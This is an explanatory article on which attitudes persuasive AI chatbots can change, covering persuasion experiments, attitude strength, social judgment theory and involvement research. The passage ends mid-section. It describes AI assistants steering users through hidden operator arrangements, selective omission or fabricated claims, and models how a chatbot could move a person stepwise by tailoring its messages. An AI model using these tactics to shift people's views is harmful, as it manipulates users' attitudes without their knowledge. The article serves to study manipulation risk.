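# Which attitudes persuasive AI can change, and what this means for manipulation risk

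## What does it mean for an AI system to move an attitude?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can change people's opinions in one conversation. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 such models on 707 political issues, in experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. On average, a conversation moved people about 9 points towards the model's side on a scale from 0 to 100. That average combines very different kinds of view (for example, a passing opinion about parking charges and a conviction about abortion), and it doesn't show which kinds changed. For about a century, psychologists have studied how people form and change such views, which they call attitudes.

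### Attitude, belief, intention and behaviour

*Attitudes* (Tormala and Rucker, 2025) defines an attitude as a person's general evaluation of a target, such as a person, object, policy or idea. Favouring rent control is an attitude, while thinking that it reduces the number of flats on the market is a factual belief. *The Psychology of Attitudes, Motivation, and Persuasion* (Albarracín, Sunderrajan and colleagues, 2021) describes such a belief as the probability a person assigns to a link between one thing and another. A tenant can believe that rent control reduces the number of flats and still favour it because she cares more about neighbours being able to stay where they are. People also often keep an attitude after forgetting most of the information behind it.

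An intention is a willingness to do something, and behaviour is what the person then does. Both follow attitudes only loosely. Albarracín and colleagues cite an average correlation of 0.52 between attitudes and behaviour, where 1 would mean perfect prediction. Behaviour also changes less than intentions do, even though intentions are closer to action than attitudes are. *Understanding the intention-behavior gap* (Conner and Norman, 2022) reports that when experimenters produce medium-to-large changes in intentions, behaviour changes by a small-to-medium amount.

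Attitudes sometimes predict behaviour poorly because researchers compare a general attitude with a single act. Tormala and Rucker describe a 1974 study in which people's attitudes to being religious predicted any single religious act poorly, but predicted an index of 100 such acts well. Still, showing that a chatbot changes attitudes to a charity does not show that it raises money. Researchers have to measure donations too, as Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) did in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, where participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children.

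### Position and strength

Two people who both rate a policy at 70 out of 100 hold the same position, but one may drop it at the first objection while the other votes on it for twenty years. Their attitudes differ in strength, which is how far an attitude resists change, lasts and guides behaviour. Researchers can't observe all of this in advance, so they rely on indicators, chiefly importance (how much the person cares), certainty (how sure the person is) and extremity (how far the position lies from neutral).

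Researchers measure an attitude's certainty and importance by asking people about them. *Testing predictors of attitude strength as determinants of attitude stability* (Conner, Wilding and Norman, 2022) surveyed 477 UK adults about six COVID-19 precautions over two months, asking, for example, how certain they were of their views on wearing a face covering and how deeply they cared about it. Of the eight indicators in the study, importance best predicted whether attitudes stayed stable and whether they matched later behaviour. These attitudes concerned health habits in a pandemic, so the ranking may not hold for attitudes about tax policy. People also care for different reasons, some because an issue touches their values and others because its outcome will affect them.

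Extremity can be read from the rating itself, without an extra question, but it doesn't always show how well an attitude will resist attack. In work from the 1960s that Tormala and Rucker review, people gave extreme endorsement to truisms they had never had to defend, such as the usefulness of daily toothbrushing, and then gave way easily when those truisms were attacked.

Strength can also change while the position stays the same. In a 2002 experiment by Tormala and Petty, participants argued against a message they disagreed with, and none of them changed their position. Those who believed they had resisted strong arguments ended up more certain of their original view than people who had seen no message. (The arguments were the same; only their description varied.) An agreement scale would not detect this change, so a chatbot that appears to have had no effect may have made someone harder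 to persuade next time.

### How an experiment measures the change

Most recent experiments share the design used in the 2026 paper by Hackenburg and colleagues. Participants read a policy statement and rate their agreement with it from 0 to 100 on three items, which the researchers average. Software then randomly assigns each participant to a persuader or a control conversation. An AI persuader is instructed to argue for the statement with facts and evidence, while in the control conversation a chatbot discusses something neutral and non-political. The conversation lasts two to ten turns (typically six, taking about 14 minutes), and participants then answer the same three items again. The effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings, adjusted for participants' initial ratings. For AI persuaders, it was 13.9 points across the first two studies in the paper.

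A study that compares people's ratings before and after they talk to an AI still needs a control group, because ratings can change for reasons other than the AI's arguments. People give slightly different answers on different occasions, and some guess what the researcher hopes to see. If the issue is AI, chatting to one about any subject can also inform people's views. Half of the twelve topics in *DeliberationBench* (2026) concerned relations between people and chatbots, so its control participants also talked to the chatbot, but about travel.

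The neutral topic matters because discussing the issue itself with a model can change opinions even when the model isn't instructed to persuade. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), an experiment with spoken conversations, opinions in the control group hardly changed, and ratings before and after correlated at 0.94. But participants who discussed the issue with a model changed their opinions, even when the model had no instruction to persuade. A researcher who used such a conversation as the control would therefore underestimate the effect.

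The choice of issues also affects the result. Someone who starts at 95 out of 100 can rise by only 5 points, however good the argument. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore picked ten policy stances with moderate public support for the first part of their 2025 experiments. This makes measurement cleaner but leaves out issues on which almost everyone already agrees.

### Percentage points, standard deviations and what an average hides

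Suppose that 2,000 people rate the statement "The city should close its centre to private cars". Half of them start at 20 and half at 60, so the average is 40. A thousand then talk to a chatbot that argues for the statement, and their average rises to 50. The other thousand talk about travel, and their average stays at 40. The effect is 50 − 40 = 10 percentage points (pp). If the travel group's average had risen to 42, the effect would be 8 pp, even though the persuasion group still gained 10.

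Other researchers use scales from 1 to 5 or 1 to 7, where a point means something different. To compare studies, researchers divide the difference by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely the answers spread around their average. In the example the SD is 20, so the effect is 10 / 20 = 0.5 SD. A study with a 7-point scale, a difference of 0.75 and an SD of 1.5 would have an effect of the same size. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) converts the results of seven studies this way, using a version called Hedges' g that corrects for a bias in small samples. However, an effect measured in SDs also depends on how much people's answers differ to begin with. Among people who already largely agree with one another, with an SD of 10, the same 10 pp change would count as 1.0 SD, even though nobody had moved any further.

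Neither number reveals who moved. Here are two ways in which the thousand treated people could have reached an average of 50:

| | Before | After, if everyone moves 10 points | After, if 200 opponents move 50 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating | 40 | 50 | 50 |
| Standard deviation | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| People above 50 (supporters) | 500 | 500 | 700 |

The same average effect, 10 percentage points or 0.5 SD, may or may not change the result of a referendum, depending on how the movement is distributed. If everyone moves by 10 points, opponents who started at 20 end at 30 and still oppose the measure, so the result stays the same. If 200 opponents instead move from 20 to 70, the measure passes comfortably.

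An average shift in attitude doesn't necessarily mean that people changed sides. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, gives the example of a drinker who walks into a bar mildly opposed to beer, talks to the barman, and leaves lukewarm about beer but still preferring white wine. But some people do change sides. In the 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, 48% of participants who initially opposed the statement supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% of those who talked to the various groups of human persuaders. The 48% may include people who would have changed sides anyway, because the control group's rate has not been subtracted. The gap between AI and human persuaders, about 16 points, is the safer figure.

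Counting supporters and averaging ratings can even lead to different verdicts on the same experiment. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, compared a chatbot with short campaign videos. On a yes-or-no measure of support the two were practically level. On the average rating the videos came out slightly ahead, by 0.059 scale points, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. (The chatbot ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model now several generations old, so the comparison is of more use as a lesson in measurement than as a verdict on AI.)

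Crossing the middle also matters for what people do. Tormala and Rucker describe a study in which Americans rated congressional candidates from 1 to 9 and reported weeks later how they had voted. The chance of voting for a candidate barely rose between ratings of 1 and 4, climbed steeply between 4 and 6, and then levelled off. The study compared existing attitudes, not newly changed ones, but it suggests that moving someone from 45 to 55 will usually affect their vote more than moving them from 10 to 20.

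### Persuasion and manipulation

These numbers don't measure whether the influence was legitimate. Simon makes the usual distinction between persuasion, which changes minds by giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, and manipulation, which skips that process by deceiving them. Influence that bypasses a person's reasoning without an outright lie is also manipulation.

In the car-free centre example, suppose a residents' group runs a chatbot under its own name and states its aim at the top of the page. The chatbot presents air-quality figures from two other cities, with links, and concedes that some shops there lost trade. This is persuasion, whatever one thinks of the proposal. It would be manipulation if the chatbot posed as a neighbour with an asthmatic child and quoted a hospital study that does not exist.

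A harder case is a general-purpose assistant whose operator has a secret arrangement with the campaign. When a user asks for help understanding the proposal, the assistant gives accurate, sourced facts but leaves out the lost trade. This is arguably still persuasion, since the user received true reasons that she could check, and every advocate selects which facts to present. But people know that a barrister or a canvasser leaves out the other side, so they discount what they hear or look for the rest. The assistant's user has no cue to do either, because she believes the facts were selected on her behalf and can't tell from the reply how they were selected.

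In principle, researchers could settle this by testing whether the concealment contributes to the attitude shift. They would tell a second group of users about the arrangement and compare the two groups' shifts. If the effect is smaller in the informed group, part of the original effect rested on a false belief about the assistant, and that part was manipulation. If it is no smaller, the facts persuaded users, although the operator still deceived them, which is objectionable on other grounds. A label reading only "written by AI" would not answer the question, because it reveals the author but not the aim.

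Even the easy case is less clear in practice, because people don't always inspect the reasons they could inspect. In the 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI persuaders made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. The share of false claims was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether participants felt that their partner had made things up, and accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. A large shift in attitude is therefore poor evidence that people weighed the arguments and found them good.

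An attitude's susceptibility, meaning how much a given attempt at influence changes it, matters for both persuasion and manipulation. Someone who has never thought about car-free city centres has few counterarguments, so both good evidence and a slanted selection of it will easily sway her. Experiments on which attitudes change in response to open argument are therefore a first guide to which ones a manipulator could change with the least effort.

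The guide is rough, though. The review *Attitude Strength* (2023) notes that scholars long assumed nearly every persuasion technique works better on weak attitudes, but recent research suggests some may work better on strong ones. Direct tests of deception are also limited. In 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, a model told to use fabricated information was no more persuasive than the same model told to use facts and evidence. But its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, so the comparison is weak evidence about how persuasive heavier deception could be.

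## What does social judgment theory predict about persuasion?

Social judgment theory tries to explain why the same message persuades one listener and irritates another. Muzafer Sherif, Carolyn Sherif, Carl Hovland and other American psychologists developed it in the 1950s and early 1960s. They argued that people first compare a message's position with their own, and that how far apart the two seem largely determines whether they change their minds. If that is right, a single rating of a person's attitude from 0 to 100, the main measure in most AI persuasion experiments, isn't enough to predict how a message will affect them. Researchers also need to know which other positions the person finds acceptable.

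### The anchor and the three latitudes

Suppose a city is debating car restrictions in its centre, with options ranging from lifting them all to banning private cars altogether. One resident finds closing two shopping streets to cars the most acceptable option. This is her anchor, the position against which she judges the others. She would also accept closing the centre to cars at weekends, so that option and her anchor both lie in her latitude of acceptance. She objects to a full ban and to lifting all restrictions, so both lie in her latitude of rejection. She is indifferent to a congestion charge, which falls in her latitude of noncommitment.

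In *Personal Involvement, Social Judgment, and Action*, Carolyn Sherif, Kelly and colleagues define that last latitude as whatever a person neither accepts nor rejects, or for any reason fails to evaluate. It therefore covers both a resident who has weighed the congestion charge and feels neutral and one who has never heard of it. Persuading the first would probably be quite different from persuading the second.

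The resident's neighbour may have the same anchor and reject every other option. The two would give the same rating on a scale, but the theory predicts that they will respond differently to a speech in favour of the congestion charge.

The idea that people judge things against an anchor came from experiments on physical sensation. In *Assimilation and contrast effects of anchoring stimuli on judgments*, Sherif, Taub and Hovland had six students lift weights of 55 to 141 grams and rate each from 1 to 6. In later sessions, the students lifted an anchor weight first, which the experimenters told them to call a 6. When the anchor weighed 141 grams, the same as the heaviest weight in the series, the ratings shifted up towards it (assimilation). When the anchor was much heavier, up to 347 grams, the same series of weights felt light and the ratings shifted towards the bottom of the scale (contrast).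 Each student made 3,000 judgments, and all six showed this pattern with only minor variation.

With attitudes, the person's own position acts as the anchor weight. A message close to it sounds closer than it is, and a message far from it sounds further away. In *Some Needed Concepts in the Study of Social Attitudes*, Muzafer Sherif added that a listener who assimilates a message is more likely to be open to its content, while one who contrasts it gets annoyed and may become more uncompromising than before. The weight judgments provide no evidence for this second step, since misjudging a weight doesn't involve changing an attitude. The step is also awkward because a listener who hears a message as nearly identical to his own view has little reason to move. The theory needs the message to sound close enough to his view to seem reasonable, but different enough to give him a reason to change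 it.

### How researchers measure latitudes

Muzafer Sherif describes a study of 406 students at three universities in the month before the 1956 US presidential election. The researchers used the method of ordered alternatives. They wrote nine statements, ranging from A, that a Republican victory was absolutely essential to the country's interests, through E, that it was hard to decide between the parties, to I, that a Democratic victory was absolutely essential. Each student received all nine statements on each of four sheets. Students marked the most acceptable statement on the first sheet, any others that were acceptable on the second, the most objectionable on the third, and any others that were objectionable on the fourth. The statements a student left unmarked on all four sheets made up that student's latitude of noncommitment.

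The great majority of students near either end of the scale rejected more statements than they accepted. This tendency was much weaker among moderates. Very few people chose the most extreme statements, even among students working for one of the campaigns.

The other method, own categories, makes its purpose less obvious to participants. People sort a large set of statements into as many piles as they like and only afterwards say which piles are acceptable or objectionable. In an early version, 300 students, about a third of them Black, sorted 114 statements about the social position of Black Americans by how favourable they were. Students with strong attitudes tended to use only three or four piles and put a disproportionate number of statements in the pile furthest from their own view. Most of the statements that seemed misplaced there were neutral. The students still put clearly worded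 extreme statements in the appropriate piles.

### What involvement does to the latitudes

In this theory, the latitudes depend on ego-involvement, which means caring about an issue because it is tied to one's values or identity. Later researchers call this value-relevant involvement. Involved people should reject more positions and be indifferent to fewer. Carolyn Sherif and colleagues report a study that shows this among Indian students in the United States who all felt favourably about India. Ten were publicly committed Indian nationalists, and ten took no part in Indian affairs. Each student sorted 50 statements about India.

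| | Piles used | Statements accepted | Statements rejected | Noncommitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten committed nationalists | 3.0 | 16.0 | 30.3 | 3.7 |
| Ten less involved students | 4.6 | 21.9 | 14.9 | 13.2 |

The nationalists rejected twice as many statements and had almost no zone of indifference. The groups differed less in how many statements they accepted, and that difference was not statistically significant, although with ten people per group only a large difference could have been. A follow-up with 67 students also found no significant difference in acceptance (17.4 statements against 19.4). Involvement seems mainly to make people reject statements they would otherwise be indifferent to. It is less clear whether it also reduces the range of statements they accept. This matters for persuasion because it determines whether a committed person will still respond to a modest proposal.

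People can be involved in an issue without holding extreme views. During the 1966 Senate race in Texas, many Democrats were undecided or lukewarm about both candidates. Those who stayed politically active rejected about as many positions as committed partisans did, while the inactive ones had wide latitudes of noncommitment. A chatbot that treats everyone near the middle of the scale as persuadable would misjudge the active group.

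### Is a wide latitude of rejection just a side effect of position?

If involvement widens the latitude of rejection, researchers can use that width to measure involvement without asking people how much they care. In 1971 the psychologist O. W. Markley objected that the width depends on where a person's own position falls on the scale. If everyone, involved or not, rejected any statement four or more steps from their own, someone at A would reject five of the nine statements (E to I), while someone at E would reject two (A and I). The person at A would look more involved, even though both are equally tolerant, because more statements are at least four steps from A.

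Carolyn Sherif, in *Comment on Interpretation of latitude of rejection as an 'artifact.'*, replied that Markley had assumed equal steps between statements, which the method of ordered alternatives was never claimed to have. But the problem arises even with unequal steps, as long as people tend to find distant statements more objectionable than near ones. She also pointed out that highly involved people make one huge pile of objectionable statements in the own-categories task, where the statements arrive in random order. This supports her case somewhat, but a person with an extreme view still faces more statements that are far from it.

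Her best evidence comes from comparing people who hold the same position. In the election research, substantial numbers of moderates rejected five or more of the nine statements, as many as a typical partisan did. These moderates also judged campaign messages differently from moderates who rejected four or fewer. Among people who sided only mildly with a candidate, the politically active rejected significantly more statements than the inactive. Differences in how much of the scale was available to reject can't explain these results, because everyone in each comparison held the same position.

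Researchers can therefore use the width of the latitude of rejection as a sign of involvement when they compare people with similar positions, but it is misleading when they compare extremists with moderates. Even among people with similar positions, they need independent evidence of involvement, such as campaign work. Otherwise the claim that involved people resist persuasion is nearly circular, because involvement is being measured by how many positions people reject.

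### Prohibition in Oklahoma

Hovland, O. J. Harvey and Muzafer Sherif published the theory's best-known test in 1957. They chose prohibition in Oklahoma, an issue on which people had real commitments. Jackman and Sherif's *Group processes and communication on the Prohibition Issue* describes Oklahoma as the only US state that still completely banned the production and sale of spirits, despite five attempts at repeal. Hovland's team recruited 183 committed supporters of the ban ("drys"), largely through temperance groups, the Salvation Army and strict religious colleges. They found only 25 committed opponents ("wets"), mostly through personal contacts. Another 290 people, not selected for their views, were mostly moderate.

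Participants first marked their latitudes on nine statements running from very dry to very wet. At a later session they heard a recorded speech that was strongly wet, strongly dry, or moderately wet. In the moderately wet speech, the speaker argued that the state should allow alcohol under proper controls.

Their judgments of the moderate speech followed the pattern of the weights. Drys and wets both heard it as further from their own position than it was, while people whose view was close to it judged its position more accurately or heard it as slightly closer to their view than it was. Listeners near the speaker's position also found the speech fair, while distant listeners called it propaganda.

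The results for attitude change were more mixed. About half of the unselected listeners moved towards the strongly wet speech, compared with just over a quarter of the drys, which fits the theory. But roughly a quarter of each group moved away from the speech, and the share should have been larger among the drys if the speech had made them more uncompromising. Most of the drys who resisted didn't change their position, though some were already at the dry end of the scale and couldn't move any further. Part of the movement in both directions is presumably ordinary variation in people's answers from one occasion to the next.

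The prohibition study alone can't show whether involvement or distance made the drys harder to persuade, because they both cared more about prohibition than the unselected listeners did and started further from the wet speech. Johnson and Eagly (1989), in *Effects of Involvement on Persuasion*, point out that studies which define involvement by group membership usually have this flaw, because members and non-members hold different positions. Their review of many experiments did find that people with high value-relevant involvement are harder to persuade.

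### How many hours should people sleep?

Stephen Bochner and Chester Insko (1966) separated the two by changing the message instead of the listener. Their participants read an essay that recommended a certain amount of sleep a night, which varied in one-hour steps from eight hours down to none. Most people think that about eight hours is right, so each hour less moved the message further from the reader's position. Half of the readers learned that the author was a Nobel Prize-winning physiologist, and the other half that he ran a local YMCA, a community and sports centre.

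When the YMCA director was the author, readers' opinions changed more as the recommendation fell from eight hours of sleep to three, and less below that. When the physiologist was the author, the change kept growing until the recommendation reached one hour, and dropped only when he advised no sleep at all. In both cases the change rose and then fell, as social judgment theory predicts, but the turning point depended on the author. A credible source seems to widen the range of positions a reader will consider.

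Other theories predict the same thing. In *Communicator credibility and communication discrepancy as determinants of opinion change*, Aronson, Turner and Carlsmith (1963) had already used cognitive dissonance theory to predict that the effect of distance depends on credibility. According to that theory, people find inconsistency between their own beliefs unpleasant and try to reduce it. A reader who disagrees with an author can reduce the inconsistency by changing her mind or by deciding that the author is incompetent, but the second is harder when the author has a Nobel Prize. The sleep experiment therefore supports the rise and fall but doesn't show that latitudes cause it.

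The sleep study also concerns a question that few people tie to their identity. Readers lowered their estimates considerably when a physiologist told them to sleep for one hour, but Oklahoma's supporters of prohibition would probably not change their views as readily.

### The theory as a rule

Later researchers turned the theory into arithmetic so that they could simulate whole populations. The original version is in Jager and Amblard (2004), in *Uniformity, Bipolarization and Pluriformity Captured as Generic Stylized Behavior*. Let *a* be a person's position and *m* the position of the message. The distance between them is |*m* − *a*|, which is what this literature calls discrepancy. Three more numbers describe the person:

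- *k* is the strength of influence, between 0 and 1
- *u* is the distance at which the latitude of acceptance ends
- *t* is the distance at which the latitude of rejection begins (it is never smaller than *u*)

The person then moves as follows:

- by *k*(*m* − *a*), towards the message, if the distance is below *u*
- by nothing, if the distance lies between *u* and *t*
- by −*k*(*m* − *a*), away from the message, if the distance is above *t*

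Suppose someone rates the car-free city centre at 20 out of 100 and doesn't care much about it, with *k* = 0.2, *u* = 25 and *t* = 50. A message at 40 is 20 points away, inside the latitude of acceptance, so she moves towards it by 0.2 × 20 = 4 points, to 24. A message at 60 is 40 points away, between *u* and *t*, so she stays at 20. A message at 90 is 70 points away, in the latitude of rejection, so she moves away from it by 0.2 × 70 = 14 points, to 6.

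Someone with the same rating who cares a great deal might have *u* = 10 and *t* = 25. The message at 40 no longer changes his attitude, and the message at 60 now shifts it further from the message's position.

| Message at | Distance | Less involved person (*u* = 25, *t* = 50) | Involved person (*u* = 10, *t* = 25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20 | +4 | 0 |
| 60 | 40 | 0 | −8 |
| 90 | 70 | −14 | −14 |

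The involved person's numbers are based on the assumption that involvement lowers both thresholds. The results from the Indian students suggest another possibility, that the latitude of acceptance stays about the same and only the range of indifference disappears. Jager and Amblard represent high involvement this way, by setting *t* just above *u*. With *u* = 25 and *t* = 30, the message at 60 still pushes the involved person down by 8 points, but the message at 40 now moves him up by 4, as much as it moves his less involved neighbour. If so, committed people are hard to persuade only of things they find objectionable, and a modest proposal works as well on them as on anyone else.

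The −14 is oddly large and is best read as an illustration of direction. The less involved person can never move towards a message by more than 5 points (0.2 × 25), but any message she rejects pushes her away by at least 10. This happens because the rule uses the same *k* for attraction and repulsion, and repulsion only operates at longer distances. Chau, Wong and colleagues (2014), in *Social Judgment Theory Based Model On Opinion Formation, Polarization And Evolution*, object that in psychological experiments backfire is generally weaker than persuasion, and so hard to detect that some psychologists doubt it exists. They use a smaller number for repulsion (0.05) than for attraction (0.2). With that change, the message at 90 moves the less involved person by −3.5 instead of −14, and the message at 60 moves the involved person by −2 instead of −8.

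The sharp thresholds are also artificial. No real person would ignore a message at 69 but move more than 10 points away from one at 71, as the less involved person does. As Chau and colleagues say, the theory describes tendencies, so the rule makes more sense for the average of many people whose thresholds differ. But an average doesn't show who moved. If half of an audience is like the less involved person in the table and half is like the involved one, a message at 40 produces an average gain of 2 points, all of it from the less involved half.

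These details matter because researchers use the rule to draw conclusions about societies. When Jager and Amblard simulated 400 people influencing one another, the population split into two hostile camps if the latitudes of acceptance and noncommitment were narrow, and reached consensus if they were wide. *Unveiling the Truth and Facilitating Change* (Mou, Wei and Huang, 2024) tried the same rule, among several, for the ordinary users in a simulated social network whose most influential members were language models. Because the equation builds repulsion into such simulations, polarisation in them is not evidence that real people's attitudes shift away from messages they dislike.

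### What happens in the latitude of noncommitment?

The rule above predicts no attitude change between *u* and *t*, but other researchers who start from the same theory expect the most persuasion in that range.

Allahverdyan and Galstyan (2014), in *Opinion Dynamics with Confirmation Bias*, represent an opinion as a spread of probabilities over possible positions, highest at the anchor. Call the listener's spread *p*(*x*) and the persuader's *q*(*x*). The listener first takes a weighted average of the two and then multiplies it by her original spread, which cuts back anything she considered very unlikely to begin with. Her new opinion is proportional to

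√( *p*(*x*) × [ *εp*(*x*) + (1 − *ε*)*q*(*x*) ] )

where *ε*, between 0 and 1, is the weight she gives to her own view. If the persuader already agrees with her, the formula returns her original opinion. It does the same if the two spreads don't overlap at all. Change has to peak somewhere in between. For bell-shaped opinions Allahverdyan and Galstyan draw the latitude of acceptance at two standard deviations either side of the anchor and begin the latitude of rejection at three. The peak falls in the strip between them, the latitude of noncommitment, for all but extreme values of *ε*.

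Others take positions between these two. Chau and colleagues expect little change deep inside the latitude of noncommitment and the most at its border with the latitude of acceptance. Johnson and Eagly describe persuasion as gradually less likely the further a message lies beyond the latitude of acceptance. A more recent simulation paper, *An opinion evolution model for online social networks considering higher-order interactions*, says only that change is possible in both latitudes.

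Some of this disagreement is about labels, because Allahverdyan and Galstyan's latitude of noncommitment is a narrow strip just outside the latitude of acceptance, close to the border that Chau and colleagues favour. Both accounts imply that a persuader should aim for the far edge of what the listener will consider. They disagree when the latitude of noncommitment is wide, as it is for people who have hardly thought about an issue. For the less involved person in the example, it stretches from 45 to 70. The 2004 rule implies that messages in that range won't persuade her, while the probability model predicts her greatest change there. This case most needs an experiment, because an AI system can discuss thousands of obscure policies with people who have no view on them.

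Unlike the simple rule, the probability model also implies that a message can change a listener's certainty without changing her position, as happened in Tormala and Petty's experiment. In the model, this occurs when the message reshapes her spread of probabilities but leaves its peak in the same place.

### Four predictions for AI persuasion

**People with a wide latitude of noncommitment should change more.** To test this, researchers would compare people who start from the same rating and hear the same arguments but differ in how many positions they leave unmarked. The reason for the prediction differs between versions of the theory. Under the 2004 rule, a wide latitude of noncommitment only prevents backfire. The message at 60 leaves the less involved person's rating unchanged and lowers the involved person's by 8, so the less involved group ends up with the higher average. In the probability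 model, people in that zone move towards the message. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by counting how many people moved in each direction, but not by comparing averages. Unfamiliar issues are a reasonable stand-in for wide latitudes, as long as experimenters remember that a person can know an issue well and still not mind how it turns out.

**Attitude change should shrink once the advocated position is far enough from a person's own.** A linear rule instead predicts that people always move by the same fraction of the distance. With *k* = 0.2, a message at 90 would then raise a person at 20 by 14 points instead of lowering her by 14. According to Allahverdyan and Galstyan, early experiments supported the linear rule, but later ones found that it holds only at small distances. Comparing opponents with supporters is a poor test because they differ in much besides distance,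 and supporters near the top of the scale have little room to rise. A better test would follow Bochner and Insko and randomly assign similar people to an AI that argues for a weekend closure, a congestion charge or a total ban. If change never shrinks, defenders of the theory could still cite Bochner and Insko's result and say that people found the AI so credible that the turning point lay beyond the range tested. Researchers should therefore measure how credible participants find the AI and commit to a range of positions in advance.

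**Messages inside the latitude of rejection should backfire.** A fair test would first find out which positions each person rejects, then randomly assign people to hear an AI argue for one of those positions or to chat about something neutral. The message backfires if the first group ends up further from the advocated position than the second. If the two groups end up level, the AI has only failed to persuade, which several versions of the theory allow. Of the theory's predictions, this one has the weakest support. The prohibition study doesn't clearly show backfire, and the laboratory experiments in *Discrepancy and Disliking Do Not Induce Negative Opinion Shifts* found none. Some psychologists don't count backfire among the theory's core claims, so its absence would count against the 2004 rule more than against the idea of latitudes.

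**An AI should persuade more by tailoring the position it advocates to each listener.** Tailoring only the wording or examples to someone's age or personality leaves that position unchanged. In the earlier mixed audience, half have *u* = 25, half have *u* = 10, and all start at 20. The best single message lies just under 25 points away. It moves the less involved half by almost 5 points and the involved half not at all, for an average of about 2.5. A persuader who knew each person's latitudes could place the message just inside their latitude of acceptance, moving the two halves by about 5 and 2 points, for an average of about 3.5.

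The gain could be larger over a whole conversation. Suppose an AI wants to move the less involved person from 20 to 60. Under the rule, she never moves if every message argues for 60. Five messages at 40 bring her to about 33. But if each message is 24 points ahead of her current position, she moves 4.8 points each time and reaches 44 after the fifth. A chatbot could adjust its messages this way by reading her replies, which a recorded speech can't do. The calculation assumes that her latitudes shift as she moves, so that a position she would have objected to at the start becomes acceptable once she is closer to it. The experiments of 1957 and 1966 gave each person a single message, so they can't show whether this happens. If her latitude of rejection stays where it was, the approach stops working once the messages reach it.

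## Does caring about an issue make people harder to persuade?

Social judgment theory predicts that people who care about an issue will be harder to persuade, because they find more positions objectionable. But people care about issues for different reasons. Suppose two residents strongly oppose a car-free city centre. One runs a shop there and fears losing customers, while the other thinks a city shouldn't tell people how to travel. Evidence that shops in similar cities gained trade might persuade the shopkeeper, who has good reason to study it, but it would do little to address the other resident's objection.

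By the 1980s, psychologists had found that being involved in an issue could make people either harder or easier to persuade. In studies that followed the Sherifs' approach, involved people usually changed their minds less. But in 1979, Richard Petty and John Cacioppo found that good arguments for a new university rule persuaded students more if the rule would apply to them. Johnson and Eagly gathered 38 studies to explain the conflict and concluded that researchers had been using "involvement" to mean different things.

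### Three reasons to care

Johnson and Eagly define involvement as the motivation that arises when an issue connects with a person's idea of who they are. They distinguish three types, depending on whether the issue connects through the person's values, goals or reputation.

Researchers mostly measured value-relevant involvement, the type that social judgment theory describes, instead of creating it. Ten of the fifteen studies sorted people by answers they gave before hearing the message, such as how important they found the issue or how wide a range of positions they would accept or reject. Three compared issues that people care about with issues they don't. Only two tried to link an issue to people's values experimentally.

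Outcome-relevant involvement means that the outcome of an issue will soon affect a person's own goals. Researchers varied it in all twenty studies, usually by changing what they told students about where a policy change would happen (their own university or a distant one) or when (next year or in ten years).

People with impression-relevant involvement care about how their opinion will look to others. The five studies of this kind of involvement include Chaiken (1980), in which some participants expected to discuss the issue later.

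Researchers can also ask people directly why they care about an issue. Cho and Boster (2005), in *Development and Validation of Value-, Outcome-, and Impression-Relevant Involvement Scales*, questioned 283 students about three social issues and two consumer products, jeans and toothpaste. For example, they asked students whether arguments about abortion bore on the core principles that guide their lives (value), whether abortion laws had much effect on them (outcome), and whether people might judge them for their opinion on abortion (impression). The answers fell into three distinct groups, as the classification implies, although the groups overlapped more for the products than for the social issues.

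### How much each type matters

For each study, Johnson and Eagly calculated, in SDs, how much more the message persuaded involved people than less involved ones. A negative number means that the people who cared more were harder to persuade. Across all the studies the average was −0.21 SD, but this hides large differences between the types:

| Why people care | Studies | Overall | Strong arguments | Weak arguments |
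|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values | 15 | −0.48 | −0.28 | −0.58 |
| Outcomes | 20 | +0.02 | +0.31 | −0.26 |
| Impression on others | 5 | −0.17 | −0.17 | −0.17 |

To classify most of the arguments as strong or weak, Johnson and Eagly asked 182 students how hard each would be to refute.

People who care about an issue because it involves their values are harder to persuade, even with strong arguments. The size of this effect is uncertain because results varied between studies, and excluding the three most unusual studies shrinks the overall effect from −0.48 to −0.32. People who care because they stand to gain or lose from the outcome are easier to persuade with strong arguments and harder to persuade with weak ones. These two effects cancel out, so the overall effect for this group is close to zero.

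The impression effect is small and may be superficial. Johnson and Eagly suggest that people who expect an audience keep to a moderate position they can defend. In one experiment, the effect disappeared when the researcher cancelled the discussion participants were expecting. This type of involvement probably matters little in a private conversation with a chatbot, which has no human audience.

### The comprehensive exam experiment

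Petty and Cacioppo explained the outcome results with what they later called the elaboration likelihood model. It describes when people are likely to elaborate, meaning think about the arguments in a message. People who are motivated and able to think about them take the central route. Strong arguments then prompt mostly favourable thoughts and weak ones mostly objections, and these thoughts shape the person's attitude. People who lack the motivation or the ability take the peripheral route and rely on a cue such as the speaker's expertise. So if an issue will affect someone personally, the quality of the arguments should matter more to them and the identity of the speaker less.

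Chaiken had already found, similarly, that people who expected to discuss the issue were influenced more by the number of arguments, six or two, and less by the speaker's likability than people who didn't. But people can notice that a message contains many arguments without thinking about them, so the number of arguments may itself be a cue. Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, therefore kept the number of arguments at eight and varied only their quality.

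Their participants were 145 students at the University of Missouri, who believed they were rating the broadcast quality of a recording. The speaker argued that students should have to pass a comprehensive exam in their main subject before graduating. The researchers varied three things:

- **Relevance.** The university might introduce the exam next year, or only in ten years, when these students would be long gone.
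- **Source.** The speech was supposedly based on a report by the Carnegie Commission on Higher Education, chaired by a Princeton professor, or on one by a class at a local high school.
- **Argument quality.** The strong version relied on statistics and other data, including a claim that such exams had reversed a decline in test scores at other universities. The weak version relied on opinions and anecdotes, such as a friend of the author who had taken such an exam and now had a prestigious academic job.

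Students then rated the exam proposal. The table shows their average attitudes in standardised units, with higher numbers meaning more support:

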